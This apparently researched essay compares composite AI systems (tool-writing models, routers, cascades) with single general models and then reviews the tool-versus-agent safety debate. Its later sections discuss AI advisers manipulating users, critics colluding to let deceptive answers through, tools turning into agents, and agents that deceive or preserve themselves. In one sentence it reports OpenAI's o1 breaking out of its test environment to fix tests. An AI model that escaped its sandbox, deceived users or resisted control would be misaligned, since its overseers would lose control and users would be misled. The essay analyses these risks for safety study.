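The *SkillEvolver* result suggests that models can write useful skills if they can test and revise them. Amazon's tool makers also improved greatly when they could see real data and correct their mistakes. Skills written by people still did better on about a quarter of the tasks in *SkillEvolver*, usually those with specialised conventions.

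### Tools that nobody uses again

A new tool extends a system's coverage only if it helps with later questions. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examines two systems that build libraries as they work. TroVE writes functions for mathematics problems, and LEGO-Prover stores lemmas, small proven statements that could help with later proofs. Neither system directly reused what it had learned, so their gains in accuracy must have had other causes. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) suggests that LEGO-Prover's lemmas were too specific to help with other problems.

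The extra computing may explain some of the gains. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) concludes that, for the same amount of computing, having a model generate more answers can sometimes work as well as building a library, or better. A function that the system uses only once is a way of working out one answer, and the system needs the general model again for the next question.

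### Two readings of the evidence

These results can support Vaniver's claim. General language models wrote the tools in all of these systems, and weaker models were worse at it. In Cai and colleagues' design, a general model also detects when a tool is missing and may answer the question in the meantime. A system that extends itself this way already contains a general model, and it can write tools only for questions that this model can interpret.

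Whether this confirms the claim depends on what counts as general intelligence, which Vaniver did not define. Someone who thinks GPT-4 is not generally intelligent could conclude that the claim was wrong, because GPT-4 wrote working tools for six different tasks.

The same results also support the narrower claim that a system needs general ability to make a tool but not to use one. GPT-3.5 could use functions written by GPT-4 to solve problems it could not solve alone. Amazon's library took about 800,000 tokens to write, and two smaller models could then use it without changes. A finished tool gives the same result every time, and people can test it before relying on it. Ordinary software development already works this way, since programmers use their understanding to write a program that runs without it.

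The tool user still has to extract the right arguments, which the smallest GPT-3 model could not do. Amazon's smaller models also needed training on examples from a larger one. People also supplied some of the understanding, through solved examples, a written procedure and rules for deciding which answers were right. They may sometimes be able to supply less, since Kujanpää and colleagues found that a version of their process without known answers did nearly as well.

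The narrower claim is most convincing for questions that recur often and have a definite procedure. Cai and colleagues' method needs six solved examples of a task. By the earlier estimate, an average rare answer type appears only about three times in 20,000 *Jeopardy!* clues, so a system would need about 36,000 clues to collect six examples. To write a tool sooner, it would need a general model that could work from the question alone, and that model could often answer the question directly.

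Many questions in the long tail also require facts that a new program cannot supply by itself. For example, a system needs a text that describes crewel to answer the embroidery clue. Cai and colleagues chose six tasks that can all be solved by calculation, and Lu and colleagues removed questions that only tested knowledge. A question about how to console a friend has no definite procedure to turn into code, so it would still go to the fallback model.

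## Composite systems compared with a single general model

If a composite system includes a general language model as a fallback, its builders could send every question to that model and drop the other parts. Those parts are worth keeping only if they make the answers better, cheaper or more current.

In most recent experiments on this question, a router chooses among language models of different sizes and prices. These models' abilities overlap much more than those of a route planner and a calculator, so the experiments are better evidence about routers than about narrow tools.

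### What a fair comparison needs

Almost any router can beat a weak model, so the baseline should be the best single model the builders could have used. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model with the highest average accuracy over all its test questions as its baseline. This slightly favours the baseline, because nobody can know for certain which model that is until the test is over, but builders can usually find a strong candidate by testing on earlier questions.

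The comparison should also hold cost equal. A system that calls three models on every question should be compared with three calls to the best of them. Suppose one model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, two others answer 60% correctly, and all three fail independently. A majority vote is then right 74.4% of the time. The best model would score 80% even if it gave the same answer on all three attempts, so spending the extra calls on the weaker models lowers accuracy.

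Response time also matters. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, two models with similar accuracy and cost took an estimated 262 and 32 seconds to respond.

The perfect-choice bound is the highest score that answer selection can reach, but it includes lucky guesses, as it did for MedRouter. Li and colleagues gave 20 small models a set of four-option science questions. The best model scored 59.3%, and a selector that picked a right answer whenever any of the 20 models gave one would have scored 97.0%. But if all 20 models had guessed at random, at least one would have been right 99.7% of the time.

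A more realistic ceiling comes from answering each set of questions with the single model that does best on that set. This shows how much a router could gain just by recognising the kind of question, without predicting which model will succeed on each one.

### Specialist language models against general ones

Li and colleagues' small models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, include some that their developers trained for finance, medicine or programming. The table compares three of these with Qwen3-8B, the general model with the highest average score in this group.

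| Test | Specialist | Specialist's score (%) | Qwen3-8B's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (finance) | Fin-R1 | 68.7 | 74.5 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 68.5 | 79.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 76.0 | 54.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 77.4 | 62.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 27.9 | 67.7 |

The general model did better in finance and medicine. The specialist medical model did no better on medical exams than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model of the same size and family, which scored 68.3%.

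The programming results are mixed. Qwen3-8B was far ahead on LiveCodeBench, so its lower scores on the other two programming tests may reflect the format of its answers more than its ability to program. The finance model matched the programming model on HumanEval, which suggests that specialist training was not the main reason for the high score there.

A specialist language model can therefore lose its advantage when a better general model appears.

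### Trying a cheap model first

A cascade sends each question to a cheap model, checks the answer, and passes the question to a stronger model only if the answer looks weak. In AutoMix, one of the cascades that Feng and colleagues describe, a small model drafts an answer and the system estimates whether the draft is reliable. If the draft seems reliable, the user gets it; otherwise the question goes to a large model.

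Suppose the cheap model costs 0.1 cents per question and the strong one costs 1 cent. Of 1,000 questions, the cheap model gets 700 right. The strong model gets 650 of those 700 right and 200 of the 300 that the cheap model missed, for a total of 850. The check accepts 90% of the cheap model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones.

The system then returns 630 right answers and 90 wrong ones from the cheap model, and sends the other 280 questions to the strong model. If the strong model does as well on these as on similar questions, it will get 205 of them right. The cascade would then answer 835 questions correctly for $3.80, compared with 850 for $10 using the strong model alone.

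The number of correct answers depends on how accurate the check is. A perfect check would raise the total to 900 for $4, which is more than the strong model gets right alone, because the cheap model correctly answers 50 questions that the strong one misses. A check that accepted 72% of the cheap model's answers at random would leave only 742 correct for the same $3.80.

A cascade also pays twice for every question it passes on. Without counting the check itself, it saves money only if:

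*share of questions passed on < 1 − (cheap model's price ÷ strong model's price)*

In this example the limit is 90%. If the cheap model cost half as much as the strong one, it would be 50%.

Li and colleagues tested FrugalGPT, a cascade from 2023, with Qwen3-235B as the cheap model and GPT-5 as the strong one. It averaged 59.7% over ten question sets and cost $59 to run. Qwen3-235B alone scored 55.7% for $7, and GPT-5 alone scored 66.0% for $126. Sending a random 44% of the questions to GPT-5 and the rest to Qwen3-235B would have cost the same as the cascade and scored about 60.2%, so the cascade's check for when to use GPT-5 gave no overall benefit. One reason is that 63% of the cascade's cost went to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which GPT-5 itself scored only 27%.

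### Predicting quality before the call

A predictive router chooses a model before any of them has answered, so it pays for only one call but has no answer to check. Feng and colleagues express the aim of most such routers as the highest quality after a charge for cost:

*score of a model = predicted quality − λ × cost*

The weight λ is how much quality the user would give up to save one unit of money. If quality is the probability of a right answer and cost is in cents, a λ of 0.1 means the user would give up ten percentage points to save one cent.

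The table works out one choice among three imaginary models. The last three columns give each model's score for different values of λ.

| Model | Predicted quality | Cost (cents) | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.798 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Medium | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Large | 0.93 | 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.33 |

The router picks the large model when λ is 0.02, the medium one at 0.1 and the small one at 0.3. On a harder question, the predictions for the small, medium and large models might be 0.20, 0.45 and 0.85. With λ at 0.1, their scores would be 0.19, 0.40 and 0.65, so the router would pick the large model.

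Which router is best depends on how much weight the user gives to cost relative to quality. Feng and colleagues compared 11 routers on general text questions with several weights. RouterDC ranked first when only quality counted and tenth when cost counted most. A claim that one router beats another therefore means little unless it specifies the weight.

### Microsoft's Switchcraft

*Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that Microsoft built for requests that need tools. The router chooses which of eight language models should write the tool call. It is a small network with 66 million parameters, and it adds at most 17 milliseconds to a request on an inexpensive processor.

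The router reads the user's latest request, a shortened list of the tools, and as much of the earlier conversation as fits. For each model, it estimates the probability of a correct call. It then picks the cheapest model with a probability of at least 0.5, or the model with the highest probability if none reaches 0.5. This rule is cruder than the weighted formula because it favors a model with a probability of 0.55 over one with 0.95 even if the better model costs only slightly more.

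To train the router, the researchers ran all eight models on requests from five public collections and compared each call with a known correct one. They did not run the tools, so the results measure the accuracy of the calls, not of the final answers. The table shows results on 12,282 new requests.

| System | Correct calls (%) | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 79.2 | $0.19 |
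| GPT-5.4 | 81.3 | $6.42 |
| GPT-5.3-chat (best single model) | 82.3 | $4.31 |
| Switchcraft | 82.9 | $0.68 |
| Perfect choice | 89.4 | $0.96 |

Switchcraft cost 84% less than the best single model. Its small gain in accuracy is not reliable, because its score of 82.9% comes from the best of 20 training runs. The average run scored 81.9%, slightly below GPT-5.3-chat, and Agarwal and colleagues say the difference is within the variation between runs.

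The paper also says that Switchcraft closes 37% of the accuracy gap to perfect choice. It measures this gap from GPT-5-nano, the cheapest model:

*(82.94 − 79.15) ÷ (89.39 − 79.15) = 37%*

Measured from GPT-5.3-chat's 82.29%, the best run closes only 9% of the gap, and the average run closes none of it.

A company that used GPT-5-nano for everything would spend $0.49 less per 1,000 calls than with Switchcraft, but would get about 38 fewer correct calls. Switchcraft's additional correct calls therefore cost 1.3 cents each. Moving from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.3-chat adds only about 31 correct calls per 1,000, at 13 cents each.

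The router could have saved more. On a separate set of requests, it picked the cheapest suitable model 41% of the time and a more expensive suitable one 42% of the time. In 7% of cases it picked a model that failed when another would have succeeded, and in the remaining 10% every model failed.

### Many routers on the same questions

Developers who test their own router can choose models, questions and baselines that favor it. Li and colleagues largely avoided this problem by testing several published routers with the same 13 large models, all from 2025, on ten sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy and the cost of answering all the test questions.

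| System | Accuracy (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.5 | $52 |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7 | $59 |
| GPT-5 alone (best single model) | 66.0 | $126 |
| RouteLLM | 67.7 | $111 |
| GraphRouter, set for quality | 67.8 | $150 |
| Avengers-Pro, set for quality | 68.6 | $124 |
| Best model for each set of questions | 69.2 | $126 |
| Perfect choice | 85.7 | $23 |

The best router, Avengers-Pro, scored 2.6 points higher than GPT-5 at about the same cost. With a different setting, it matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. It sorts the training questions into 64 groups by meaning and records how well each model does in each group. It then sends a new question to the model with the best record in the nearest group, after allowing for cost.

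Avengers-Pro's gain over GPT-5 came from a few kinds of task where GPT-5 was weak. On SWE-bench, a set of software problems, GPT-5 scored 16.7% and Avengers-Pro scored 35.2%. This was almost exactly the score of Claude Sonnet 4, the best single model on that set. The router also gained 9 points on short factual questions and 6 on following instructions. It scored slightly lower than GPT-5 on the other seven sets. A builder who knew about these weaknesses could have got most of the gain with a few fixed rules.

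No router beat the rule that uses the best model for each set of questions, so the routers had learned to recognise kinds of question but added little beyond that. Tests with the 20 small models showed a similar limit. Avengers, the version of the same router that ignores cost, was right on only 24.6% of the questions that at most three of the 20 could answer.

OpenRouter's automatic router, a commercial service, did much worse. It chose from a larger list of models that included GPT-5, yet it averaged 49.7% accuracy on the nine sets it could attempt, while GPT-5 averaged 65.6% on the same nine. The router cost about 23% less than GPT-5.

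*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 routers on 8,400 questions, but each router chose from its own set of models. GPT-5 scored highest, at 74.0%. The researchers listed it as a router because OpenAI built one into the GPT-5 family, but they reported the same score for GPT-5 as a single model, so the test doesn't measure what OpenAI's router added. Microsoft's Azure router, which could choose among OpenAI's models, including the GPT-5 family, scored 68.1% at about one twenty-sixth of GPT-5's cost.

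Lu and colleagues ranked the routers and also tested 42 single models, so the two can be compared. Of the eight open routers with published model lists, seven scored lower in the main results than at least one single model on their own list. The eighth, MIRT-BERT, scored 66.9%, the same as DeepSeek's general model, which was on its list. These routers were mostly meant to save money, so a small loss of accuracy could be worthwhile, but the results provide no evidence that routing improved the answers.

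Some routers also stopped being good value on unfamiliar material. On 100 questions about long documents, a router called CARROT scored 25%, down from 67.2% on the main test. Another, vLLM-SR, scored 42% and cost more than GPT-5, which scored 71%.

Feng and colleagues used 18 open models and reported a 14.6% relative improvement over "the strongest fixed-model baseline". This figure matches the relative gap on general text questions between RouterDC, at 80.6%, and a rule that always picks the model with the most parameters, at 70.3%. The largest model is not necessarily the best, so this baseline may be too easy to beat.

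EloRouter, a harder baseline in the same table, ignores the question and always uses the model that won the most comparisons in training. It averaged 44.7% over seven tests of text, memory, images, video and data over time. Of the 11 routers that read the question, the best, GraphRouter, averaged 45.5%, and nine averaged less than EloRouter. Those nine include all three that route in several rounds, which averaged only 22% to 23%. Reading the question did help on general text, where GraphRouter scored 80.5% and EloRouter 64.2%. RouterDC scored highest on general text but had the lowest overall average of the eight question-reading routers that make a single choice.

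The researchers also asked 15 people on Slack to choose one answer from each pair they were shown. A router that used each user's preferences matched their choices 83.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for EloRouter.

Neither of the 2026 comparisons is fully independent. Some of the *LLMRouterBench* researchers also developed Avengers-Pro, and some of the LLMRouter researchers developed GraphRouter. In each comparison, the researchers' own router had the highest average. This makes the results that count against routing more convincing, since the researchers had no obvious motive to produce them.

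### What search and code tools add

A single general model can also use tools, which makes it a different kind of composite system, in which one model handles most of each task. *ToolOrchestra* compares models with and without tools for searching the web, searching stored documents and running code. The table gives scores on Humanity's Last Exam and on FRAMES, a test of factual reasoning. Cost and time are averages per question over the two tests.

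| System | Humanity's Last Exam (%) | FRAMES (%) | Cost (cents) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2 | 24.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B with tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.7 | 58.2 | 27.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with tools | 19.8 | 63.5 | 76.2 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 23.4 | 66.3 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 with tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| Trained router with tools and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

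Tools raised GPT-5's score on the exam by 11.7 points, far more than the 2.6 points that the best router gained by choosing among models, although the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. With tools, GPT-5 cost about five times as much and took five times as long. The smallest model gained little from tools, which suggests that a model needs considerable ability to use what it finds. All these models date from 2025, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

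The trained router in the last row is a version of Qwen3-8B that could also call specialist models for mathematics and programming, and large general models, including GPT-5. On both tests, it scored about 2 points higher than GPT-5 with tools, for less than a third of the cost.

This is the best result here for a composite system, but the system still relied on a strong general model. The router's score on the exam fell to 22.0% when the researchers removed GPT-5 from its list and replaced the other models with ones it had not seen in training. That is below GPT-5's score without tools, but above the scores of the other models that managed the same new list.

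Extra modules can also make a system worse. GPT-5's score on the exam fell from 35.1% to 21.2% when it could call other language models as well as the basic tools, because it relied heavily on GPT-5-mini. A builder who adds modules to a strong model therefore has to test whether the model still does the work itself when it should.

### Easy, hard and current questions

Overall averages hide large differences between easy and hard questions. Lu and colleagues called a question easy if at least 20 of their 42 models answered it correctly, and hard if at most four did. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the cost per 1,000 questions in brackets.

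| System | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.1 ($5.68) | 68.6 ($14.80) | 27.5 ($35.73) |
| Azure router | 93.3 ($0.30) | 59.5 ($0.63) | 17.9 ($1.05) |
| MIRT-BERT | 95.9 ($0.10) | 56.8 ($0.17) | 7.1 ($0.26) |

On easy questions, MIRT-BERT did as well as GPT-5 for less than a fiftieth of the cost. On hard ones, GPT-5 gave 204 more correct answers per 1,000 questions for an extra $35.47, or about 17 cents per additional correct answer. That price is easier to justify for a medical decision than for a trivial question. Routing among models therefore suits a service with many routine questions, while a user with a few difficult ones will usually do better with the strongest model available.

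A system would ideally send only the hard questions to the strong model, but it has to identify them first. Lu and colleagues could sort questions by difficulty because they already had answers from 42 models, but a router has only the wording to judge by, and a short question can be very hard.

For questions about current conditions or private records, access to the data matters more than the choice of model. A composite system or a single general model can answer them if it can call a module that has the data. The router comparisons use fixed questions with known answers, so they don't measure access to current information, which is one of the strongest reasons to use narrow modules.

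## Whether a system of narrow tools is safer

Safety might justify a composite system even where a single general model gives better answers. The 2012 debate was mainly about the danger that a very capable AI would pursue goals its makers never intended. A question-answering system can also do harm by making ordinary mistakes or by helping someone with bad intentions. A design that reduces one of these dangers may not reduce the others.

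The basic case for the composite design is that each module has a narrow task, so a faulty route planner only gives bad directions. Software can also record the calls and results that the modules exchange, so developers can see which module produced an answer and from what inputs. The system only displays its answers, so a person decides what to do with them.

Researchers have argued about whether a system of narrow tools is safer much more than they have tested it. The experiments on routers and selectors measured accuracy and cost, not harm, though some of their results are relevant to parts of the argument. For example, call records help developers trace an error afterwards but are less useful for preventing one. Nearly all the failed calls that Yu and colleagues audited looked normal, so an inspector could not have spotted the mistake without knowing what the user meant.

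### Drexler's collection of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the fullest case that a system of narrow tools is safer. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described general intelligence as a growing collection of services, such as translation, driving and engineering design, in a model he called Comprehensive AI Services. These services include developing new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a single AGI could. Research programs and people improve the components from outside, and no component has the job of rewriting itself.

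Drexler argues that building a system from separate parts makes it safer because developers can test each part in several settings, keep it fixed once it works, and reuse it elsewhere. They can also limit what information it receives, what it remembers between tasks, and how much computing it uses. They can do all this without understanding how a neural network works internally.

In Drexler's model, a system with a narrow task can have broad knowledge. A good translation program may need knowledge of sport, chemistry and history, but it still only converts text from one language to another. He left open how many other tasks are like translation in this way.

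Drexler also considered what to do if developers could not trust any of the individual systems. In his "composite oracle", a varied set of systems proposes answers and another set criticises them. A deceptive answer reaches the user only if every critic lets it through. He argued that collusion is easier among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly, and hard to sustain among many systems that differ in training and purpose, keep no memory between questions and have little information about one another's circumstances.

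Suppose each of five critics misses 30% of deceptive answers. If they miss answers independently, about 0.2% of deceptive answers get past all five. If they all miss the same answers, 30% get past, and four of the critics add nothing. Giving every critic a veto also blocks more good answers. If each one wrongly rejects 5% of good answers, again independently, together they block about 23% of them.

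Kim and colleagues found that language models share mistakes, which suggests that independence is hard to achieve. Critics with the same weaknesses can fail together even without colluding, and the shared mistakes are not evidence that they collude.

Drexler acknowledged that, under his model, advanced services would make it easier to build dangerous agents, could help people who intend harm, and could produce applications that harm the people they please. In 2023 he thought his general picture fitted the development of AI quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had expected.

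### A general system that only answers

Steven Byrnes (2019), in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, made a separate argument about a single, very capable system that only answers questions. He assumed that researchers had already made its answers honest and free of manipulation, and asked whether the system would be worth having if other people could build more useful agents.

Byrnes argued that society will eventually have to agree on a limit, because however safe the best available design is, somebody will be able to build a more powerful and less safe one. He thought oracles were a good place to set that limit. Outside inspectors could more easily check compliance with a rule that an AGI may only put pixels on a screen than with a rule about how much an agent may affect the world. A rogue employee might also find it harder to turn an oracle into a freely acting agent than to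 remove the restraints from an existing agent. If people needed something more powerful, they could ask the oracle how to build a better oracle or a safe agent.

One commenter objected that nobody knows how to build an oracle that is not secretly an agent. Byrnes replied that his argument assumed a solution to that problem. Another commenter warned that people might remain formally in charge but have little influence on what happened. In 2022, Byrnes added a note saying that the post has some errors and no longer reflects his thinking.

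Byrnes's argument gives only limited support to a composite system. He did not object to narrow automated systems, so a set of calculators and route planners would not need his defence. A system with a very capable fallback model might need it, but could break his rule by using ordinary modules. For example, a web search sends messages to other computers before anything appears on the user's screen, and Byrnes expected an oracle to have no internet connection.

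### Explaining a plan to the user

Karnofsky's tool works out the best action and then explains it to the user. Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that the explanation requires a second optimisation. To explain a plan well, a program must model what the user believes, predict how each possible explanation would change those beliefs, and choose the explanation with the best predicted result. The program is then choosing an action for its effect on a person, even though the action is only words.

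He used an example from Viliam_Bur, in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the disease is incurable and will soon be fatal, because it predicts that the person will then commit suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky argued that changing the goal creates other problems. A program that aims for good outcomes may tell a useful lie, and one that aims for happiness may persuade the user to take drugs.

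This objection is weak when applied to most narrow modules. A route planner, for example, displays every route in the same way and has no model of the user's beliefs. A commenter in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* similarly replied that a tool design tends to separate searching for an answer from choosing how to present it.

The objection applies more strongly to the part of the system that decides what the user sees, though how strongly depends on that part's training goal. Watson's ranker learned from clues with known answers, so its training did not reward answers for their effect on people. A selector trained on user approval learns which answers people like. In Si and colleagues' study, people accepted most of the right answers but also more than half of the wrong ones. Training on such approval would therefore favor accuracy to some extent, but it would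 also reward many convincing mistakes.

A selector that picks one of three finished answers has few opportunities to exploit this weakness, because it cannot write a more persuasive answer. A model that merges answers can write one, and so can a fallback model. Module developers may also adapt to the selection rule. Alexa's second-stage router took a skill's popularity into account, and under such a rule developers gain by making their answers more appealing, even if the answers are no more accurate.

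Drexler offered a partial solution for systems that give advice. Designers can optimise advice for the result that would follow *if* the user accepted it, rather than for the expected result of giving it. This example shows the difference, assuming that advice the user ignores has a value of zero.

| Advice | Value if followed | Chance that the user follows it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
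| Better plan, described plainly | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Better plan, exaggerated | 10 | 90% | 9.0 |
| Worse plan, described plainly | 7 | 80% | 5.6 |

A program that maximises the last column exaggerates. One that maximises the value if followed chooses the better plan, but it scores the same whether it exaggerates the plan or describes it plainly, so its designers still need a separate test of accuracy. The method assumes that the wording affects whether the user follows the plan, but not how well the user carries it out.

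Drexler warned that competition could undo this solution, because the most popular adviser may be the one that flatters its users best. A simple ban on manipulation would be hard to write. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that nobody has found a principled way to distinguish manipulation from good advice, since both can change what people want.

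Yudkowsky also raised a problem that does affect narrow modules. If a program proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to verify that the protein will fold as predicted, so the user's freedom to reject the answer offers little protection. Developers can test the module on proteins with known structures, and scientists can test the new protein in a laboratory, but both checks happen outside the user's conversation with the system.

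### Harmless parts in a harmful whole

A composite system can fail even if every module passes its tests. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that harmless parts do not guarantee a harmless whole. Transistors and wires do not model people or pursue goals, yet if an AI agent can run on a computer at all, people can build one from them. Wentworth added that checking every logic gate while a malicious program ran would do almost nothing to stop it.

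Suppose a hospital's system has a database of patient records and a web search program, and a doctor asks whether a patient's symptoms fit a rare disease. The database returns the correct record, the router copies the patient's name and symptoms into a search query, and the search program sends the query to an outside company. Both modules have worked as their developers intended, but the system has disclosed private medical information. Testing each module separately would miss this fault, but checking the calls between them could catch it.

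Wentworth's argument proves that tool-like parts can form an agent, but not that they usually will. One commenter replied that engineers already combine simple parts into very large systems that people can understand, such as chip factories and the Linux kernel. This commenter was more worried that equally powerful systems that nobody understands might be much easier to build. Another commenter doubted that anyone understands such large projects well enough to guarantee their safety.

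The safety of such a system may depend largely on how its parts communicate. A third commenter suggested that a fairly large network of safe parts could stay safe if its connections were well designed and had few unexpected effects. Wentworth agreed that this described his view, but he considered ordinary language a poor way to connect parts because it loses and leaks information. A route planner that returns a number of minutes is easier to check than a language model that sends paragraphs of instructions to other models.

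How much a system behaves like an agent depends partly on its router. A system that calls one module, shows the result and stops has little opportunity to act like one. A language model that reads each result and chooses its next call, for up to 50 turns, is working towards a goal over many steps, even if that goal is only to answer the user. Drexler also warned that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and called for further study of how to prevent it.

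### The pressure to build agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools will lose to agents in usefulness, so builders will turn their tools into agents. Part of the argument is economic. When a person has to approve each action, that step limits the speed of the whole process:

*greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the time taken by the person*

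If human review takes up half the time a task takes, even an instantaneous AI can only double the speed. A firm that trades shares in microseconds can't accept that limit. Branwen also argued that people check a tool less as they come to trust it, and gradually lose the skill to check it. In chess contests between teams that combined people and programs, he wrote, the human partners were causing losses by about 2007, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong move.

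The other part of the argument is that a program should learn and answer better if it can choose which data to study, how long to compute and when to consult outside sources. An agent can also behave like a tool by choosing not to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well.

The results in *ToolOrchestra* support a limited version of this second claim, since GPT-5 did much better on hard questions when it could search and run code. It chose these actions itself, but its final output was still an answer. The result therefore shows that letting a system act while it looks for an answer is useful, but not that users would gain by letting it act on the answer.

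Drexler accepted that the need for speed will push people to hand over some decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. He thought strategic decisions were different because they leave time for thought. He also argued that a system that can make an excellent decision can offer a person several excellent options. On this view, people in charge have good reasons to keep their authority and lose little by doing so. Most questions typed into a question-answering system also leave time to read the reply.

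However, users who have time to check answers may still check them badly. The example system with a 72% success rate fails on about 280 of 1,000 questions. If it gave a wrong answer to each of those, and users accepted 56% of the wrong answers, as in Si and colleagues' study, they would accept about 157. That study was small and used general quiz and reasoning questions, so the rate could be quite different for experts working in their own field.

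Stuart Armstrong described another route from tool to agent in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). A planning tool looks for the plan that makes the best use of its owner's resources, and its most valuable resource may be the tool itself. The best plan could then be for the owner to let the tool act. This argument applies to general planners, not to a program that searches only a network of roads, which cannot propose such a plan. A fallback model could.

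### Scientist AI and the case for tools

Two proposals from 2025 revived the debate with language models in mind. In the first, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argued that current training methods can produce agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves. They proposed a non-agentic system called Scientist AI as an alternative. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Researchers could use the system to speed up science, including AI safety research, or as a guardrail that checks the actions of AI agents.

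Scientist AI would have general knowledge, which makes it closer to Byrnes's oracle than to a collection of narrow tools, so older objections apply to it. Branwen thought the possibility of a tool learning to plan like an agent was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. Training a system to predict instead of act may therefore not prevent agent-like behaviour. Wentworth's argument also applies if Scientist AI is used as a guardrail, because an agent combined with a guardrail is still an agent, and its safety depends on what the guardrail misses.

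Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, made the second proposal in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay first posted in 2023 and revised in 2025. He considers systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence the most dangerous. A driverless car is autonomous and intelligent but not general, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, has only intelligence. *Keep the Future Human* calls on governments to prevent systems that combine all three, as they have restricted nuclear weapons, and to encourage powerful tools that people can trust. The Future of Life Institute lists legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation among the measures he has since supported.

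Aguirre's test gives different results for different composite systems. The narrow programs that Vaniver described would be general only as a group, and they would have almost no autonomy. A current system with a strong fallback model is already general and intelligent, so its safety under this test depends on how autonomous it is. Its builders can add autonomy gradually, by allowing more turns or adding modules that send messages and make purchases. A regulator would have to decide at what point the system stops being a tool.

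Critics doubt that builders can or will stop there. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers cannot make an AI docile just by wanting it to be, because training for effectiveness also tends to make AIs more driven. It cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. It adds that AI companies are trying to build agents because customers want them. The o1 case is an observation, but of a general model with access to a computer. It is evidence about what a fallback model or a language-model router might do, but provides little evidence about a calculator.

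Aguirre proposes regulation to counter the commercial pressure, whereas Drexler expected a collection of services to meet most needs without AGI agents. Regulation would be hard to apply if a commenter on Byrnes's post is right that no clear line separates narrow AI from AGI, because a company could then describe each upgrade as one more improvement to a narrow system.

### A guess at the size of the benefit

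One forum commenter guessed that a set of language models that each know one subject would be 95% as useful as one model that knows all the subjects, and 20% as dangerous. The commenter admitted to having no real evidence and cited, as weak support, only the continued success of "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parts for each input. However, developers train those parts together inside one general model, so their success is poor evidence about separate models.

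The results in *LLMRouterBench* allow a rough check on the first number. The specialist finance model scored 92% as high as the general model Qwen3-8B on a finance test, and the specialist medical model scored 86% as high on medical exams. Both figures are below 95%, but the models had different developers and training, so the figures do not show how much specialisation alone lowers performance.

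The second number is harder to check, and it probably depends on which danger is meant. Splitting knowledge among many models might make it harder for any one of them to carry out a complicated plan, but it would do much less to stop someone from misusing a specialist virology model. Testing the estimate would require an agreed measure of danger and two systems of similar ability, one general and one made of specialists.
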